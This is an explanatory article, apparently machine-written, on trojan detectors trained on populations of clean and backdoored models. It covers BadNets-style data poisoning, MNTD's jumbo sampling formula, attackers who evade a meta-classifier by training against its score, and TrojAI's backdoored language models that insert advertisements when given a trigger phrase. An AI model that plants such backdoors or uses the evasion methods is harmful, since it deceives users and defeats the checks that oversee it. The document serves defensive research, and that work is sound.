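# Reference model populations and how well trojan detectors trained on them recognise unseen attacks

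## Trojaned networks and detectors trained on collections of models

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the network works as its user expects. Trojan detection is the attempt to find out whether a network contains a trojan, ideally before anyone relies on the network. One family of detectors treats this as a classification problem in which each example is a whole network. The defender collects hundreds or thousands of clean and deliberately trojaned models, called a reference population, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart.

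### How a trojan gets into a network

The standard example of a trojaned network is the US street-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than 1%.

Gu and colleagues considered two victims, a user who pays someone else to train a network and a user who downloads a pre-trained network and adapts it to a new task. Either user will probably check the network's accuracy on held-out images and accept the network if its accuracy is high enough. Those images do not contain the trigger, so the trojaned network passes. Adapting the network does not reliably remove the trojan. When Gu and colleagues retrained their US sign classifier to read Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average with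 the trigger in the picture.

The attacker plants the trojan behaviour by poisoning the training data. They copy some of the stop-sign photographs, paste a yellow square on each copy and change its label to "speed limit". They then add the copies to the other images and train the network in the usual way. To fit the changed labels, the network learns to respond to the square. Every other image still has its correct label, so accuracy on ordinary images hardly drops.

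Attacks also differ in what the trigger does. In a single-target attack, every input with the trigger gets the same label, such as "speed limit". In a narrower version, the trigger affects only one class, such as stop signs. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every label. Gu and colleagues built a handwritten-digit classifier that, when the trigger was present, labelled each digit as the next one up, so a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. Some detection methods fail on all-to-all attacks because the errors don't share a single label.

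Trojans occur in language models as well as image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme at the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes language models that answer a question correctly and then, if the prompt contained a trigger phrase, advertise a fictional product.

The definition is hard to apply because clean networks can behave like trojaned ones. A network that keeps getting one category wrong may contain a trojan, or its developer may have trained it badly. Clean networks also have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone optimises after training to make the network fail, and a small patch with this effect looks much like a trigger. Networks can also learn trigger-like shortcuts without an attacker, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues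 describe false positives as a major issue throughout TrojAI. The programme tried to reduce them by building models with high accuracy and some robustness to adversarial examples, but did not fully succeed.

### Where a defender can look

A defender can inspect the inputs, the training data or the network itself. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe the trade-offs between these approaches in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*.

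Input-level detection checks whether a given input contains a trigger. STRIP, for example, overlays each incoming image on several clean ones and tests whether the network's prediction stays suspiciously confident. This check must run on every input for as long as the network is in use. Dataset-level detection looks for poisoned examples in the training data. A buyer or downloader rarely has that data, and an attacker who changed the network's parameters directly may have left no poisoned examples.

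Model-level detection classifies the whole network once, before deployment. It suits someone who has a finished model from an unknown source and little else, which is the situation *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) assumes. Model-level detection was also the focus of TrojAI, and it is the harder problem because the defender has neither the trigger nor the poisoned data.

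One way to detect a trojaned network is to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method, computes for each label the smallest change that makes the network assign any input to that label. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, the method flags the network. This works when the attack uses a small trigger and one target label, as the method assumes. All-to-all attacks create no such shortcut to a single label, and Neural Cleanse detected them barely better than chance on both image datasets that Xu and colleagues used. It also cannot handle a network with only two classes, because it needs other labels to compare against. Kolouri and colleagues add that the search takes a lot of computation if the defender has to repeat it for every pair of source and target classes.

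Trained detectors are appealing because nobody has to specify in advance what a trojan looks like inside a network. The defender supplies networks labelled as clean or trojaned, and the detector learns to tell them apart. These examples might also teach it to ignore ordinary misclassification, if the clean models make enough such errors.

### The recipe

Xu and colleagues call the general technique, which has four steps, meta neural analysis. Other researchers had already used it to infer facts about a network's training data or structure.

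1. Train many networks, some with the property of interest and some without. This gives a list of pairs (f₁, b₁), …, (fₘ, bₘ), where each f is a network and b is 1 if that network contains a trojan and 0 if it does not. The networks that the defender trains for this purpose are shadow models.
2. Turn each network into a list of numbers of fixed length, its feature vector F(f).
3. Fit an ordinary binary classifier to the pairs of feature vector and label. Since it classifies models, its usual name is a meta-classifier.
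4. Compute the feature vector of the target model, the one under suspicion, and feed it to the meta-classifier, which returns a score for how likely it is that the model contains a trojan.

The trojaned half of the population is hard to build because the defender does not know what the attacker did. Xu and colleagues trained a version of their detector on clean models only and had it flag any target that looked unusual. This worked very well on records of household and business electricity use. For reasons they did not explain, it was close to useless on handwritten digits, and no better than chance for one type of trigger. Their main detector therefore also learns from trojaned shadow models, which they produced by drawing attack settings at random from a broad distribution.

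Two kinds of feature are common. One consists of the network's outputs on a fixed set of chosen inputs, or queries. With ten queries and ten classes, the feature vector is the 100 output scores laid end to end. The queries need not look like real images. Xu and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the queries by gradient descent, together with the meta-classifier, to separate clean from trojaned shadow models as well as possible. Kolouri and colleagues arrived at much the same design and named their optimised inputs universal litmus patterns. In their tests, random noise without tuning was enough for handwritten digits but unreliable on traffic signs and on a set of small natural images. Tuning requires access to the insides of the shadow models, which the defender has. The defender needs only the target model's outputs, so the method works on a model behind a web service.

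The other kind of feature comes from the parameters alone, without running the network on any inputs. Reese and colleagues describe a pipeline that computes statistics for each layer, or each channel within a layer, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and various norms of the weights, sometimes with the singular values of the weight matrix added. A standard classifier such as a random forest then uses these features to predict whether the network is trojaned. Summary statistics have an advantage over raw weights because the neurons in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Reordering moves the raw weights but leaves their mean and singular values unchanged. The method is fast, but it requires the full parameters, and Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on smaller models for which a reference set existed.

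### Two measurements

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. If 200 photographs show a stop sign with the trigger sticker, and the network labels 190 of them as speed-limit signs, the attack success rate is 95%. Clean accuracy is measured on inputs without the trigger. A competent attacker wants both to be high, which is not difficult in practice. The attacked models of Xu and colleagues had success rates between 90% and nearly 100%. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), 60 face-recognition networks misclassified an average of 99% of the poisoned images and correctly classified 98% of the clean ones.

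Anyone building a reference population also has to check the attack success rate, because a network that was poisoned but did not learn the trojan is a clean network with the wrong label. Kolouri and colleagues ensured that all their poisoned models had success rates above 90%, and Xu and colleagues dropped some combinations of attack and dataset where the trojan did not take hold. Their detection results therefore mostly cover trojans that work well.

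AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of them (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

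AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six leaves it at 0.89, although a user who flags everything above 0.5 would then flag nothing. TrojAI at first ranked its teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, and the teams spent much effort adjusting their probabilities and clipping the extreme ones. Reese and colleagues say that this is why the programme moved to AUC, which measures how well a detector separates trojaned models from clean ones.

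A detector with a high AUC still needs a cut-off, and one that suits the reference population may not suit a new batch of models. AUC also doesn't reflect how rare trojans are. Test sets are usually about half trojaned, whereas Xu and colleagues point out that in practice most models are benign. A detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would probably have an AUC above 0.9. If it were run on 1,000 downloaded models, 10 of which contained a trojan, it would flag 9 of the trojaned models and 99 clean ones.

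### What the population leaves out

The detector is trained on trojans its builder thought to make, but an attacker may use a different kind. Once the population of models is built, the rest of the method is ordinary supervised learning, which can be expected to work well on new examples that resemble the training examples. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trojan from outside the population resembles those inside it in the features the detector uses. All trojans may leave a common mark on a network, or the detector may have learned something particular to how its builder planted them.

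An attacker can also deliberately evade the detector. Xu and colleagues tested the worst case, in which the attacker has the meta-classifier and its queries and adds the detector's score to the training loss. The resulting trojaned models always evaded the basic detector, with negligible loss of accuracy or attack success. In a second version of the detector, the defender fixes the meta-classifier's parameters at secret random values and tunes only the queries. This raised the AUC under attack to between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the dataset and trigger type.

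Most attackers will not have the detector to hand. Their models can still differ from the population in at least six ways:

- Trigger type. The population may contain small square patches while the attacker uses a faint pattern over the whole image, a colour filter, or a patch that only works in one part of the picture.
- Malicious goal. A detector that has seen only single-target attacks may meet an all-to-all one. Outside classification the goals are more varied still: some TrojAI models for locating objects in images failed to mark an object that carried the trigger.
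- Insertion method. Poisoning is the usual way to build a population because it is easy to automate. An attacker can instead edit the weights of a finished model, or release one whose trojan stays dormant until the user fine-tunes it. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, also list trojans in software libraries and in hardware. A detector that reads only the model's weights may have nothing to find there.
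- Training data. Some mismatch here is almost unavoidable. Xu and colleagues gave their defender 2% of each training set and their attacker 50%, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, clean shadow models reached 39% accuracy against 61% for clean target models. The defender may also have to use a different dataset altogether.
- Architecture. Query outputs keep the same length as long as the number of classes does. Layer-by-layer weight statistics do not, since a deeper network has more layers to summarise.
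- Training procedure. An attacker who trains the network can choose the learning rate, the batch size and much else. The starting point probably matters more. Networks trained from separate random starts end up with very different weights, while those fine-tuned from one published model stay close to it and to each other, and a defender who has the original can subtract it.

A real target can differ in several of these respects at once. Xu and colleagues tested the first five, one at a time.

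## Jumbo sampling: drawing attack settings at random

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker did can still list the things attackers usually vary: where the trigger sits, how large it is, what it looks like, how visible it is, which label it produces, and how much of the training data carries it. Xu and colleagues train their detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), on thousands of shadow models, drawing each of these settings at random for every trojaned model. They call this jumbo learning, but jumbo sampling is a clearer name because only the way of drawing the settings is unusual.

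### One formula for many triggers

A single formula turns a clean input into a poisoned one:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

y′ = y_t

Here x is a clean input, x′ is its poisoned copy, and y′ is the label the copy gets. The other symbols make up the attack setting:

- m is the mask. It has one entry for each number in the input (784 for a greyscale digit of 28×28 pixels), and each entry is 0 or 1. The mask fixes the trigger's shape and place.
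- t is the pattern, which has the same size as x and holds the trigger's own values.
- α is the transparency, between 0 and 1.
- y_t is the target label.

The multiplication is entry by entry. Where the mask is 0, the second term vanishes and the pixel keeps its value, and where it is 1, the pixel becomes a mixture of pattern and picture, (1 − α) · t + α · x. The trigger is a solid patch when α = 0, like the Post-it note on the stop sign, and is barely visible when α is close to 1.

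The formula therefore covers the two poisoning attacks that Xu and colleagues start from. In a modification attack, m is 1 on a small patch and α is 0. In a blending attack, m is 1 everywhere and α is high, so a faint pattern covers the whole input. The formula also applies to other kinds of data, such as sound recordings, where the mask selects a stretch of time.

### From a drawn setting to a shadow model

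Xu and colleagues give the procedure as an algorithm. The defender starts with a clean dataset D of n inputs and repeats these steps for each trojaned shadow model:

1. Draw a random setting: m, t, α, y_t and a poisoning rate p.
2. Make a copy of D.
3. Choose n × p inputs from D at random, rounding down.
4. Apply the formula to each chosen input, and add the result to the copy with its new label.
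5. Train a network on the enlarged copy and add it to the population.

Suppose the task is reading handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, and the defender has 2% of them, or 1,200. Say the draw gives a 3×3 square near the lower left of the image, nine random pattern values (one for each pixel of the square), α = 0.6, target label 7 and p = 0.2.

One of the chosen images is a 3 whose tail runs through the square. A pixel on the tail has brightness 0.9, and the pattern value at that spot is 0.2, so the new brightness is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62. The pixel beside it is black background, with brightness 0, and the pattern value there is 0.7, so its new brightness is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The defender changes the other seven pixels of the square in the same way and leaves the remaining 775 pixels alone. The result is a 3 with a greyish smudge near its tail and the label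 7.

The defender does this to 240 images, always with the same square, pattern and label. About 24 of them will already be 7s, so their labels don't change. The network then trains on 1,440 images.

The algorithm adds the poisoned copies and leaves the originals in place. The training set therefore contains the same 3 twice, once labelled 7 and once labelled 3, and the two images differ only in the smudge. The poisoned share of the final training set is p / (1 + p) rather than p. This share is a sixth in this example and a third at the highest rate in the distribution.

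### What the distribution contains

Xu and colleagues built populations for five tasks: MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, one-second recordings of ten spoken commands, electricity records from homes and businesses, and film reviews. The small triggers differ by task.

| Task | Small trigger, at a random place | Pattern values |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Square of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels | Each uniform between 0 and 1 |
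| Spoken commands | Stretch of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 seconds | Each uniform between 0 and 0.2 |
| Electricity records | Stretch of 1 to 5 hours | Each uniform between 0 and 0.2 |
| Film reviews | Phrase of 1 or 2 words | Each word drawn from the whole vocabulary |

The defender draws a trigger the size of the whole input with 20% probability and a small trigger otherwise. The transparency α is uniform between 0.8 and 0.95 for an input-sized trigger. For a small trigger, α is 0 with 25% probability and otherwise uniform between 0.5 and 0.8. The target label is uniform over the classes, and p is uniform between 0.05 and 0.5. Transparency doesn't apply to words, so attacks on the film reviews only insert phrases.

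Under these probabilities, about 20% of the trojaned models in an image population have a faint trigger over the whole picture, 20% have a solid patch, and 60% have a see-through patch. The full population has 2,048 trojaned and 2,048 clean shadow models, so the three trigger types account for roughly 410, 410 and 1,230 models respectively. Another 256 trojaned and 256 clean models are used for validation.

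The draws cover only a small part of the possible settings. A square that lies fully inside a 28×28 digit image can have 2,606 combinations of size and position, or 26,060 with ten target labels. The roughly 1,640 patch models can include at most about 6% of these, and the share is even smaller once pixel patterns are counted, because they hardly ever repeat. MNTD therefore relies on the meta-classifier to interpolate between the settings it was trained on.

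Other reference populations covered a narrower range of attacks. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the triggers Kolouri and colleagues used for their litmus patterns were fixed geometrical patterns in a square. Random settings are still in use. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar strategy to make 288 networks that locate objects in photographs, choosing the trigger's pattern, size and position and the poisoning rate at random. They used these networks to test trojan detectors, since their own method needs no reference population.

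The clean shadow models in MNTD share one dataset and differ only in their random starting weights, whereas Wang and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size of their clean networks. This matters because anything that varies only among the trojaned models can become a clue for the meta-classifier. Training length is one candidate. The poisoned copies enlarge the dataset by 5% to 50%, so a trojaned shadow model gets proportionally more updates than a clean one over the same number of passes through the data.

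### How weak the shadow models may be

Clean shadow models are less accurate than clean target models, at 39% against 61% on CIFAR-10, 66% against 83% on spoken commands, and 95% against 98% on digits. Xu and colleagues regard this gap as part of the scenario, since a user who could train a good model would have no reason to download one.

The target models are weak as well. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), which reran the original code, gives the training settings as 100 passes over the defender's data for each shadow model and 4 passes over the attacker's data for each target, in batches of 100. On CIFAR-10, that is about 1,000 updates for either kind of model. Four passes leave a network far from fully trained. In the same reproduction, a trojaned ResNet18, a standard image network, classified 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images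 correctly. A model that someone would download is probably more like that ResNet18 than the 61% target model.

Shadow models can have low accuracy without harming detection. The detector in *TRIGS* (2023) uses features from a network's gradients, and its shadow models were trained on 4% to 10% of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small natural photographs. Detection was already excellent with 6% of the data, provided that the shadow and target models had the same architecture.

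A more serious problem is that the trojaned shadow models may not contain trojans at all. The algorithm has no step that checks this, and Xu and colleagues give attack success rates only for the target models. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* reports that shadow models with patch triggers had an average attack success rate of 86% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, while those with blended triggers had 0% and 2%.

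The likely reason is that a pattern contributing 5% to 20% of each pixel is too faint to learn from about a thousand images. If so, the poisoned copies act as ordinary images with wrong labels, which would reduce the network's accuracy. The blended-trigger shadow models labelled only 74% of clean digits correctly, against 95% for the clean shadow models.

If the original population was similar, about a fifth of the models it labelled as trojaned had no working trojan. MNTD still detected blended-trigger target models extremely well, as the results below show. The meta-classifier may have picked up a trace that poisoned training leaves even when the trojan fails, or it may have applied what it learned from see-through patches to blended triggers. The published numbers don't distinguish between these explanations.

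Builders can avoid the problem by filtering, as Kolouri and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues kept a trojaned network only if its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and labelling objects, was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. But filtering removes the attacks that are hardest to plant, and it could remove a whole trigger type from a population built on little data.

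### Detection on attacks the distribution covers

For the main test, Xu and colleagues trained 256 clean target models per task and 256 trojaned models for each applicable attack. The attacker drew solid patches or blended patterns from the same ranges as the defender, but the defender did not reuse any exact setting from the target models.

The meta-classifier is a small two-layer network that uses ten tuned queries. The table lists its AUC alongside those of the version trained only on clean models and the best of four other detection methods that Xu and colleagues adapted to each task.

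| Task and trigger | MNTD with jumbo sampling | MNTD, clean models only | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 0.9977 | 0.6163 | 0.9243 |
| MNIST, blended | 0.9999 | 0.5 or less | 0.8994 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.9195 | 0.6399 | 0.8837 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.9545 | 0.7377 | 0.8145 |
| Spoken commands, patch | 0.9990 | 0.8745 | 0.9121 |
| Spoken commands, blended | 0.9983 | 0.8591 | 0.9668 |
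| Electricity, patch | 0.9810 | 0.9436 | 0.5650 |
| Electricity, blended | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9348 |
| Film reviews, phrase | 0.8923 | 0.5 or less | 0.9570 |

With jumbo sampling the mean is about 0.97, and only the film review task falls below 0.9. A method that searches the training data for poisoned examples did better on that task, but people who download a model seldom have that data. Xu and colleagues also caution against drawing strong conclusions from the last column, because two of the four methods were designed to find poisoned inputs or training examples, and they averaged those methods' scores to judge a whole model.

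The film reviews needed a different kind of query because gradient descent tunes a query in small steps, and words can't be changed in small steps. Xu and colleagues instead tuned the numerical vectors into which the network converts words, and fed those vectors straight into the target model. The defender then needs access to the layer that receives them, so on text the method no longer works from outputs alone.

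Without query tuning, the AUC fell by as much as 30 percentage points. On MNIST, the queries tuned on the jumbo population concentrate on small local patterns. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because most of the trojaned shadow models have small local triggers. If they are right, the mixture of triggers in the population affects which queries the detector uses to test every later model.

These results are from 2019 on small networks, and the attacks come from the family the defender sampled. MNTD did poorly on a different kind of network when *TrojanDec* (2025) applied it to trojaned encoders, which learn without labels to turn images into features for a later classifier. MNTD's detection accuracy there was between 51% and 56%.

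### Leaving out the trojaned examples

The clean-only version tests how much the trojaned half of the population contributes. It uses the same kind of meta-classifier and also tunes its queries, but minimises a different quantity:

½ · l₂(θ) + (1/ν) · (average of max(0, ρ − sᵢ)) − ρ

Here sᵢ is the meta-classifier's score for clean shadow model i, θ is the meta-classifier's parameters, and ρ is a cut-off that training also adjusts. The last term favours a high cut-off. The middle term adds a penalty for every clean model that scores below the cut-off, and the constant ν sets how heavy that penalty is. The first term keeps the parameters small, since otherwise the meta-classifier could raise all its scores just by making them larger. After training, a target model that scores below the cut-off looks unlike the clean models.

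This was useful on the electricity records and spoken commands but failed on film reviews and digits. The table lists the worst cases only as "≤50%", which could mean that the detector guessed at random or that it consistently rated trojaned models as more normal than clean ones.

The difference in quality between shadow and target models does not seem to explain where the clean-only version fails. A large gap could make every target look unusual next to the weaker shadow models, so that a detector of unusual models could not tell clean targets from trojaned ones. But the clean-only version failed on film reviews, where the gap was smallest (73% accuracy for the shadow models and 75% for the targets). It did best on electricity records, where the gap was large (an AUC on the task itself of 0.80 for the shadow models and 0.96 for the targets).

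The queries may be another explanation. On MNIST, the clean-only version ended up with queries that look roughly like digits, which fit the clean models best. But a trojaned network is built to behave normally on ordinary digits, so digit-like queries may be poor at distinguishing it from a clean one.

Adding the trojaned models never lowered the AUC, and on blended MNIST triggers it turned a useless detector into a nearly perfect one. A meta-classifier can learn how clean models vary from clean models alone, but it needs trojaned examples to learn which departures from that pattern a trojan causes. The target models in this comparison had the same kinds of trojan as the population, so the gain may not extend to other kinds.

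### Widening the distribution

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not capture every trojan. They say that if a new kind appears, the defender can change the distribution to include it. The size of that change depends on the attack.

A heart-shaped patch fits the formula because the mask can have any shape, so the defender just has to sample hearts as well as squares. An all-to-all attack does not fit, because y′ = y_t gives every triggered input the same label, so the second line of the formula has to change. Wang and colleagues mention attacks that warp the image slightly or alter its frequencies. No fixed pattern t can reproduce warping, because the change to each pixel depends on the pixels around it. The defender has to replace the poisoning steps altogether to cover an attack that edits the weights of a finished network.

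In each case, the defender also has to train new shadow models and then the meta-classifier. This took about 14 hours on one graphics card for the original population, so computing time is a small obstacle for networks of that size.

The harder requirement is that someone has noticed the new attack and understood it well enough to automate it, with settings that vary sensibly from one draw to the next. The attack must also work when the defender carries it out, and all-to-all attacks did not work on spoken commands and film reviews. Blended triggers fit the formula perfectly, but they too seem to have produced hardly any working trojans in the shadow models.

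*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) gives an example of widening a reference population. In its setting, an authority uses a pool of its own models to check a provider's models. The researchers began with 40 clean and 40 poisoned models. They then added 50 models from adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the detector in mind, and 50 clean models, making 90 of each kind. They included only adaptive models whose trojan worked on at least a quarter of triggered inputs. They knew what to add because they had run these attacks themselves. An authority facing an outside attacker would first need a published description of the attack or a captured model that contains it.

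## How the TrojAI programme generated its models

TrojAI is the largest documented effort to build reference populations, and its evaluators had to choose which attacks to include. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a collaboration between IARPA, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. IARPA's November 2024 programme sheet, *TrojAI*, also lists the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories as evaluators. It names ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as the four lead contractors that developed the detectors.

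The work went in rounds, each with its own kind of network. For most rounds the evaluators made a training set, which they published, and two further sets, which they withheld for testing. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in all, about half of them trojaned, with 3,258.6 gigabytes of weights. Grouped by kind of network, their list of datasets comes to this:

| Kind of network | Datasets | Models | Gigabytes | Example of a trojan |
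|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task text models | 6 | 6,882 | 1,088 | A phrase in a review flips the verdict |
| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042 | A polygon turns one traffic sign into another |
| Cybersecurity models | 6 | 2,568 | 44 | Certain file properties make malware look harmless |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 4 | 1,912 | 61 | A pattern on the floor sends the agent into lava |
| Object detectors | 2 | 918 | 208 | The network overlooks a zebra with a patch on it |
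| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815 | A phrase makes the model add an advertisement |

Language models make up 1% of the TrojAI networks but take up a quarter of the storage, while the 360 networks that classify PDF files fit into 61 megabytes. Evidence from thousands of models therefore exists only for fairly small networks.

### The software

In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) released the Johns Hopkins laboratory's tools as open-source Python modules. The datagen module makes the poisoned data, and the modelgen module trains networks on it.

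Datagen builds each example from entities, such as the outline of a sign, a sticker or a paragraph. A transform changes an entity, for instance by rotating it, resizing it or applying a colour filter. A merge inserts one entity into another at a fixed or random place. A pipeline is an ordered list of transforms and merges, and running it produces the dataset. To put a trigger on a handwritten digit, the user loads the digit and a small symbol as two entities, rotates the symbol if needed, and merges it into the digit.

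The plan for the experiment is separate from the images and consists of three tables, for the training data, the clean test data and the triggered test data. Each row gives a file, its true label, its training label and whether it contains the trigger. For example, a stop sign with a sticker would have "stop" as its true label and "speed limit" as its training label. A builder can change the share of poisoned examples by editing a table, without making new images.

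Modelgen takes a configuration that names the data, the architecture, the training method and the number of networks to train. It trains the networks on one computer or across a cluster, then measures each one's accuracy on clean test data, on triggered test data, and on clean examples of the classes that the attack targets. The third measurement reveals errors that overall accuracy can hide. If a network with ten equally common classes starts to misclassify a fifth of its clean stop signs, its overall accuracy drops by only two percentage points.

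As a demonstration, Karra and colleagues trained networks on MNIST to read a 4 as a 5 when a trigger was present. They combined six poisoning rates between 5% and 50%, two trigger shapes, fixed or random placement, rotation or none, and three batch sizes. They trained 15 networks for each of the 144 resulting configurations, or 2,160 in total. They counted a network as successful if it scored at least 95% on both the clean and the triggered test data.

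The share of networks that passed (the model yield) depended heavily on the attack. One trigger was a small symbol shaped like a flipped Greek lambda. When it was unrotated and in a fixed position, 43 of 45 networks passed at 50% poisoning. When its position was random, 41 of 45 passed at 5% poisoning, but only 6 of 45 at 50%. This is probably because networks detect a trigger less reliably when its position varies, so they begin to misclassify ordinary 4s when many of the 4s in their training data are labelled 5.

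Filtering out the failures would therefore remove most of the networks with randomly placed lambda triggers and heavy poisoning, and the builder would have to train many more to replace them.

### One network from the second round

NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* documents the second round. The networks classify synthetic traffic signs that don't exist in reality, and each has between 5 and 25 signs to tell apart. Suppose the plan calls for a ResNet50 with 12 signs and a polygon trigger that affects one of them. The evaluators would then proceed roughly as follows:

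1. Take a street photograph from a public driving dataset, such as Cityscapes or KITTI, as the background.
2. Take one of the 12 signs as the foreground. Tilt it as if the camera saw it from an angle, rotate it by up to 30 degrees either way, and paste it somewhere in the scene. Add image noise and, for some networks, rain or fog.
3. In a chosen share of the pictures of sign 2, put a red polygon on the sign and change the label to sign 3. The share of poisoned images in this round lay between 1% and 50%.
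4. Put the same polygon on some pictures of other signs and leave their labels correct.
5. Train the ResNet50 on all the pictures, and accept it if it classifies more than 99% of clean images correctly.

The finished network classifies sign 2 as sign 3 when the sign has the red polygon on it, and otherwise classifies all 12 signs correctly. Reese and colleagues call this a one-to-one trigger because it maps one source class to one target class. Along with the network, NIST published the signs, some example images, the polygon, the configuration for datagen and modelgen, and a file recording whether the network contains a trojan.

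### Varying factors by design

Besides ranking detectors, the evaluators wanted to learn what makes a trojan hard to detect. They therefore used statistical design of experiments, in which the experimenter deliberately varies a few factors and measures the effect on the outcome.

The first round, which NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* documents, had three primary factors:

- The architecture was ResNet50, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121.
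- The trigger covered about 6% or about 20% of the sign, give or take 4 percentage points.
- The poisoned share was about 10% or about 50%, give or take 5 percentage points.

These levels make 12 combinations, so an even spread would put about 42 of the round's 500 trojaned training models in each. This balance lets a researcher compare small triggers with large ones without the risk that most of the large ones are in ResNet50s.

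Other properties varied at random from one network to the next. In the first round these were the trigger's colour and its number of sides, from 3 to 12. NIST listed their values for every network in a metadata file, so researchers can also look for patterns that nobody planned to test. The remaining properties, including the weather, the viewing angle and the position of the sign, varied from image to image because any competent sign classifier has to cope with such changes.

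NIST then plotted detection error, measured as cross-entropy, against each of the three primary factors. The points showed no clear pattern, and NIST concluded that none of the three predicted how hard a trojan was to detect in that round. The evidence is fairly thin, because NIST judged the scatter plots by eye, and badly calibrated scores, which cross-entropy penalises, could obscure a real effect. The conclusion also applies only to the ranges the round covered, and all its triggers were single-colour polygons.

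In the second round, the primary factors were the number of classes (around 10 or around 20), the trigger type (polygon or whole-image filter), and the number of classes under attack (one, two or all). Architecture became a recorded factor, and the number of network types rose from three to more than 20. Trigger size now ranged from 2% to 25% of the image.

The design therefore supports comparisons within a round much better than between rounds. If a detector did worse in the second round than in the first, the cause could be the filters, the new architectures, the extra classes or the fainter poisoning.

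### Filters, conditions and several triggers at once

A filter trigger changes the colours of the whole picture, for example by giving it a sepia tone. NIST used five filters in the second round (Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster). Many detection methods assume that a trigger is a compact object in one place, like a polygon. Reese and colleagues note that filter triggers defeat methods that search for a small patch with a large effect on the output.

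TrojAI (2020), in *Round4 Is Now Live*, told participants in December 2020 to expect subtler triggers, several of them in one network, and conditions on when they fire. Reese and colleagues describe three conditions for image triggers:

- Class: the trigger works on one kind of sign and does nothing on the others.
- Place: the trigger works only in a certain position, such as the bottom left of the sign.
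- Colour: a red polygon works, while the same polygon in any other colour does nothing.

Each condition reduces the number of inputs that expose the trojan. A tester who tried the right polygon would see nothing unusual if they put it on the wrong sign, or in the wrong corner of the right sign. A trigger without such conditions is much easier to find by chance, because it makes the model give the target label to inputs of every class.

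Networks in the programme had up to four triggers. One trigger might make a network label class 2 as class 3, while another made it label class 5 as class 1. Two triggers could also share a source class, so that a red polygon changed the label from class 2 to class 3 and a blue one changed it to class 4. The method allows more than four triggers, but the evaluators stopped there because more triggers raised the risk of ordinary misclassification, which detectors could mistake for a trojan.

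Trojans could do more kinds of damage in object detectors, which mark every object in a picture with a box and a label. A trigger could delete a box, add a false one, move a box off its object or change its label. It could affect only the object it was on or every object of that class in the picture. In one real-world image, the evaluators put the trigger in the middle of a roundabout, where it could pass for public art. They also gave some polygons a texture to make them harder to reconstruct.

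### Text

In February 2021, TrojAI announced in *Round5 is Now Live* (2021) that it was moving from images to sentiment classification, which is judging whether a text is favourable. Later rounds covered recognising names, answering questions and summarising, and the programme added large language models in 2024.

A text trigger was a word or short phrase somewhere in the input. Some phrases were odd combinations of words and others common idioms. According to Reese and colleagues, odd combinations made more precise triggers, but readers were more likely to notice them. Idioms attracted less attention, but ordinary users might type one and set off the trojan by accident.

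The evaluators wrote the first trigger phrases by hand, with a fixed response to each. In the first language-model round, this made the trojans too easy to find. The fine-tuning data repeated one trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", so often that the model always completed the phrase when given just "mercury". A defender could therefore find a trigger by looking for phrases that the model completed with unnatural confidence.

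Such memorised phrases come from how the evaluators planted the trojan, and an attacker who used a different method might not leave them. A detector trained on these models could learn to recognise the phrases and miss trojans planted in other ways.

For the later rounds, the evaluators used an open Llama model to write altered answers to a large set of questions. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the response now varied, with the trigger changing the content of the answer, for instance by adding an advertisement. The trojaned models also generated advertisements that fitted the user's question and were not in their training data.

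### Agents and malware classifiers

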